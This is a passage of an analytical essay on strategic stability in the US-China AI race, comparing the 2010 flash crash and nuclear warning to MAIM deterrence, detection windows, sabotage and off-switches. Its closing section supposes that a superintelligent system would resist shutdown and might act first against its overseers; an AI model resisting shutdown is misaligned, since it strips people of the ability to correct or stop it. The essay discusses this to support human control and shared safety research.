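The stock market offers a rough comparison. CFTC and SEC staff found that many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too fast, so that people could check the data. Each firm stopped separately, and the market stayed open without them. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at least 60 percent away from the shares' prices minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny, even as futures were recovering. Futures trading had paused for everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return.

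Regulators at first suspected a similar problem at the New York Stock Exchange, which had its own rule for slowing trading in a falling share. Euromoney's *FX comment* explains that such a rule may work when one exchange handles most of the trading, but by 2010 much of the trading had moved to other exchanges, which could continue trading the share. The final report did not treat this as a main cause of the crash.

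In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for all American exchanges, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, they had to stop trading it for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this circuit breaker with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent price and trigger a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band.

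The five-second pause was enough on May 6 because orders only needed time to arrive, and nobody had to learn anything new. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, when people would have to work out what the news meant. A nuclear alarm is more like major news, because people have to interpret it.

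### Why rival states cannot call a pause

CME Group could stop the E-mini because every trade passed through its computers. It needed nobody's consent, no trader could gain by continuing to trade during the halt, and everyone restarted together. The SEC had similar power over the stock exchanges, so within weeks of the crash it could impose a common rule for halting trading. Exchanges also canceled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

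No authority has that power over the United States and China. A pause would rest on their promises to each other, and each would have to worry that the other was breaking its promise. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet if the countries play only once, both choose sabotage. Players who expect to meet again have more reason to keep a promise, but less so if one of them believes the next breakthrough will decide the contest permanently.

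Companies that operate under one government are in a better position because that government could order all of them to stop, much as the SEC did with the exchanges, but it could not give the same order to their foreign competitors.

### A deadline the rival can change

Some strategists want to use threats in place of the missing authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that tries to dominate the others through AI to face sabotage before it succeeds, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks,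 strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as preemption. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes building an AI system, based on intelligence about what the rival is building. This brings back the pressure to act early that survivable nuclear forces are meant to remove.

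The time available is a subtraction, as it is for a president facing a missile attack:

**Decision window = time from the first visible sign to a decisive lead − time to notice, confirm and disrupt the project**

Suppose a rival needs 12 months to turn fully automated AI research into a decisive lead. If noticing this takes three months, confirming it takes two, and disrupting it takes one, six months remain to decide whether to act. If the rival needs only six weeks, those steps leave no time to decide.

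Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. A critical commentary, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that a breakthrough could happen before anyone reliably detected it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that waiting until AI takes over the research means reacting at the last possible moment. No developer has reported handing all its research over to AI, so experience can't settle how long the process would take. The longer projections may be right, but a deterrent that depends on them offers little protection if they are wrong.

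Gravity sets an ICBM's flight time, although an attacker can shorten the warning by moving submarines closer. The pace of an AI project depends much more on choices, such as how many chips to buy and how much safety testing to do, so a rival can deliberately bring the deadline forward or push it back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. MIRI wants to draw the line much earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. An earlier line would be easier to monitor and would leave more time to respond, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

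A perceived deadline can affect decisions even if it isn't real. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had. Some believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, would gain a lasting advantage. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

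Whether a state would carry out MAIM's threats is far from certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall et al. point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

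Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tries to put numbers on this, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent**

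These are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a strategy can depend on several plausible steps and still probably fail.

### When the decisions never stop

The race to build AI takes months or years, but some moves within it, such as cyberattacks and the defenses against them, can take seconds. In 1979 American command posts held 78 conferences on possible threats, or about one every five days. Suppose software instead has to judge one possible attack every minute and responds wrongly once in a million times. Over a year of 525,600 decisions, the chance of at least one wrong response is:

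**1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^525,600 ≈ 41 percent**

Officers could not confer about every case. They would have to write rules in advance and step in only for exceptions.

A constant stream of decisions makes it faster to show that errors are rare. Showing that American officers made mistaken launches in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conferences would have required about 30,000 conferences, which would have taken about three centuries at the pace of 1979 and early 1980. Software making a decision every minute would reach that number in three weeks. However, nearly all of those decisions would be routine, so a clean record would still be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a major crisis.

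### Keeping something in reserve

Submarines let a president wait because they can still retaliate after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) seek something similar for AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the AI race unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

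A country's nuclear weapons might themselves be the reserve. Delaney argues that even superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them, partly because states can cut their command systems off from outside networks. Dozens of warheads might survive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for a similar view. They also cite analysts who fear that AI could locate submarines or create an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis."

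For a company, the reserve could be whatever keeps it operating after an accident or a competitor's breakthrough. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to a marathon. According to RAND's summary of the paper, even a modest advantage in resilience could help firms or countries that fall behind early to pull ahead later. This is most plausible if accidents are frequent and damaging.

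The comparison with submarines weakens if a lead in AI feeds on itself. A submarine's missiles are about as destructive after an hour's wait as before it. Now suppose two AI projects double their capability every six months and one is three months behind, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If the leader automates its research and doubles every month for half a year, while the other keeps its old pace, the gap becomes:

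**1.4 × 64 ÷ 2 ≈ 45 times**

The follower's reserve may be far too weak even if it survives intact. Stealing the leader's model could close some of the gap, although Delaney notes that China might lack the computing power to use it as well as the leader does.

A reserve also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

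A state could try to do both by protecting its power grid and nuclear forces while leaving its largest AI data centers exposed. But exposed data centers would resemble missiles in silos. Their owner might rush to gain an advantage from them before a rival destroyed them, and the rival might expect that and attack sooner. AI Frontiers describes this as a preemptive spiral.

### Confirming what a rival is doing

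In November 1979, officers could check NORAD's screens against satellites and radars that detected missiles in different ways. The 2010 market had no such independent check. Share prices were falling largely because trading programs had connected them to the futures market, even though they seemed to confirm the fall in futures independently.

Indicators of AI progress could mislead in the same way. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Satellite images of new data centers would not correct the mistake, because the cloud service would need data centers too. Officials would need a second source that showed what the chips were being used for.

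Even then, the most important progress may be invisible from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Counting chips would not have revealed the ideas behind it. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and that they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

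Inspections would be the best remedy, but they are hard to obtain. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. But *Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on inspections alone, and states could begin with espionage and a vaguer threat. Their first decisions would then be made with the worst information, and could start a conflict.

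*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a country that has planned and practiced sabotage can act on a misreading much faster than one that has not.

Another difference from radar is that the rival can interfere with the evidence. A state might hide its progress or spread false reports to avoid sabotage, and spying that helps one side verify the other's work may also help it steal that work. In a cyberattack lasting seconds, the second source of evidence would have to be automatic, such as records on a separate machine that the attacker could not alter.

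Officials might save some time by setting thresholds beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes warning levels for a loss of control over AI, meant to help officials judge when to intervene. But faster detection does not make the evidence easier to understand. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, warns that AI-assisted warning in Asia's disputed waters could leave governments less time to interpret the evidence and consult, and push them to take precautions before they understand what they are seeing.

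### Steps that can be undone

Bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could shut them down again. An organization facing a possible AI-driven attack could take similar steps, such as disconnecting part of its network, suspending its own automated systems or switching to a backup. These steps cost money and take time, but they don't harm the rival if the alarm is false.

The lower levels of MAIM are partly reversible too. MIRI points out that developers whose training run has been sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved version. This reduces the damage from a mistaken attack but also the effectiveness of a justified one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

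Delaney sees a use for weak measures, since gradual escalation shows a rival where the limits are and leaves time to negotiate. But the signal works only if the rival notices it. Engineers might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault, then learn the real cause months later in the middle of a crisis. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

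At machine speed, small steps can also add up before anyone reconsiders them. In 2010, for example, no single order from the selling program crashed the market. If two states let software answer each hostile act with a slightly stronger one, they could escalate through many levels before anyone could place a telephone call. One safeguard would be to let software take only protective steps on its own side's systems and require a person's approval for anything that damages the rival's. A fast attack might succeed while that person was deciding, so a state following this rule would need a reserve to fall back on if it does.

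### Who can hold back

A rule stopped trading automatically at 2:45:28 p.m. People had used their judgment earlier, when they wrote the rule, and used it again afterward, when they canceled trades. In contests that take seconds, the closest equivalent to a skeptical duty officer may be an automatic stop that only a person can lift. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between states, with inspections and joint off-switches. A company could give someone the authority to stop a system without first proving it dangerous.

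Holding back protects people only if it affects the outcome. A nuclear alarm has to pass several levels of command, and a person at any of them can reject it. If three people each have an 80 percent chance of rejecting a false alarm and judge it independently, it gets past all of them less than 1 percent of the time:

**0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent**

In an AI race, one developer's refusal doesn't stop the others. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of avoiding a dangerous step in a given year, the chance that all ten avoid it is:

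**0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent**

The least cautious participant determines the result, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." A government could reduce the danger among its own companies by giving a regulator the power to stop all of them. The problem remains between governments, where a leader who held back alone might fear handing victory to the other side.

The off-switch may also fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that, besides losing the race or starting a war, people could lose control of the AI. A superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. If people feared losing control and the system expected them to shut it down, both might have an incentive to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate. People would therefore have to stop the system before it became capable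 of preventing a shutdown.

This shared danger gives rivals a reason to help each other, because no state benefits when another loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues recommend that rivals share research on how to keep AI under control, even without a wider agreement. They compare this to the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.
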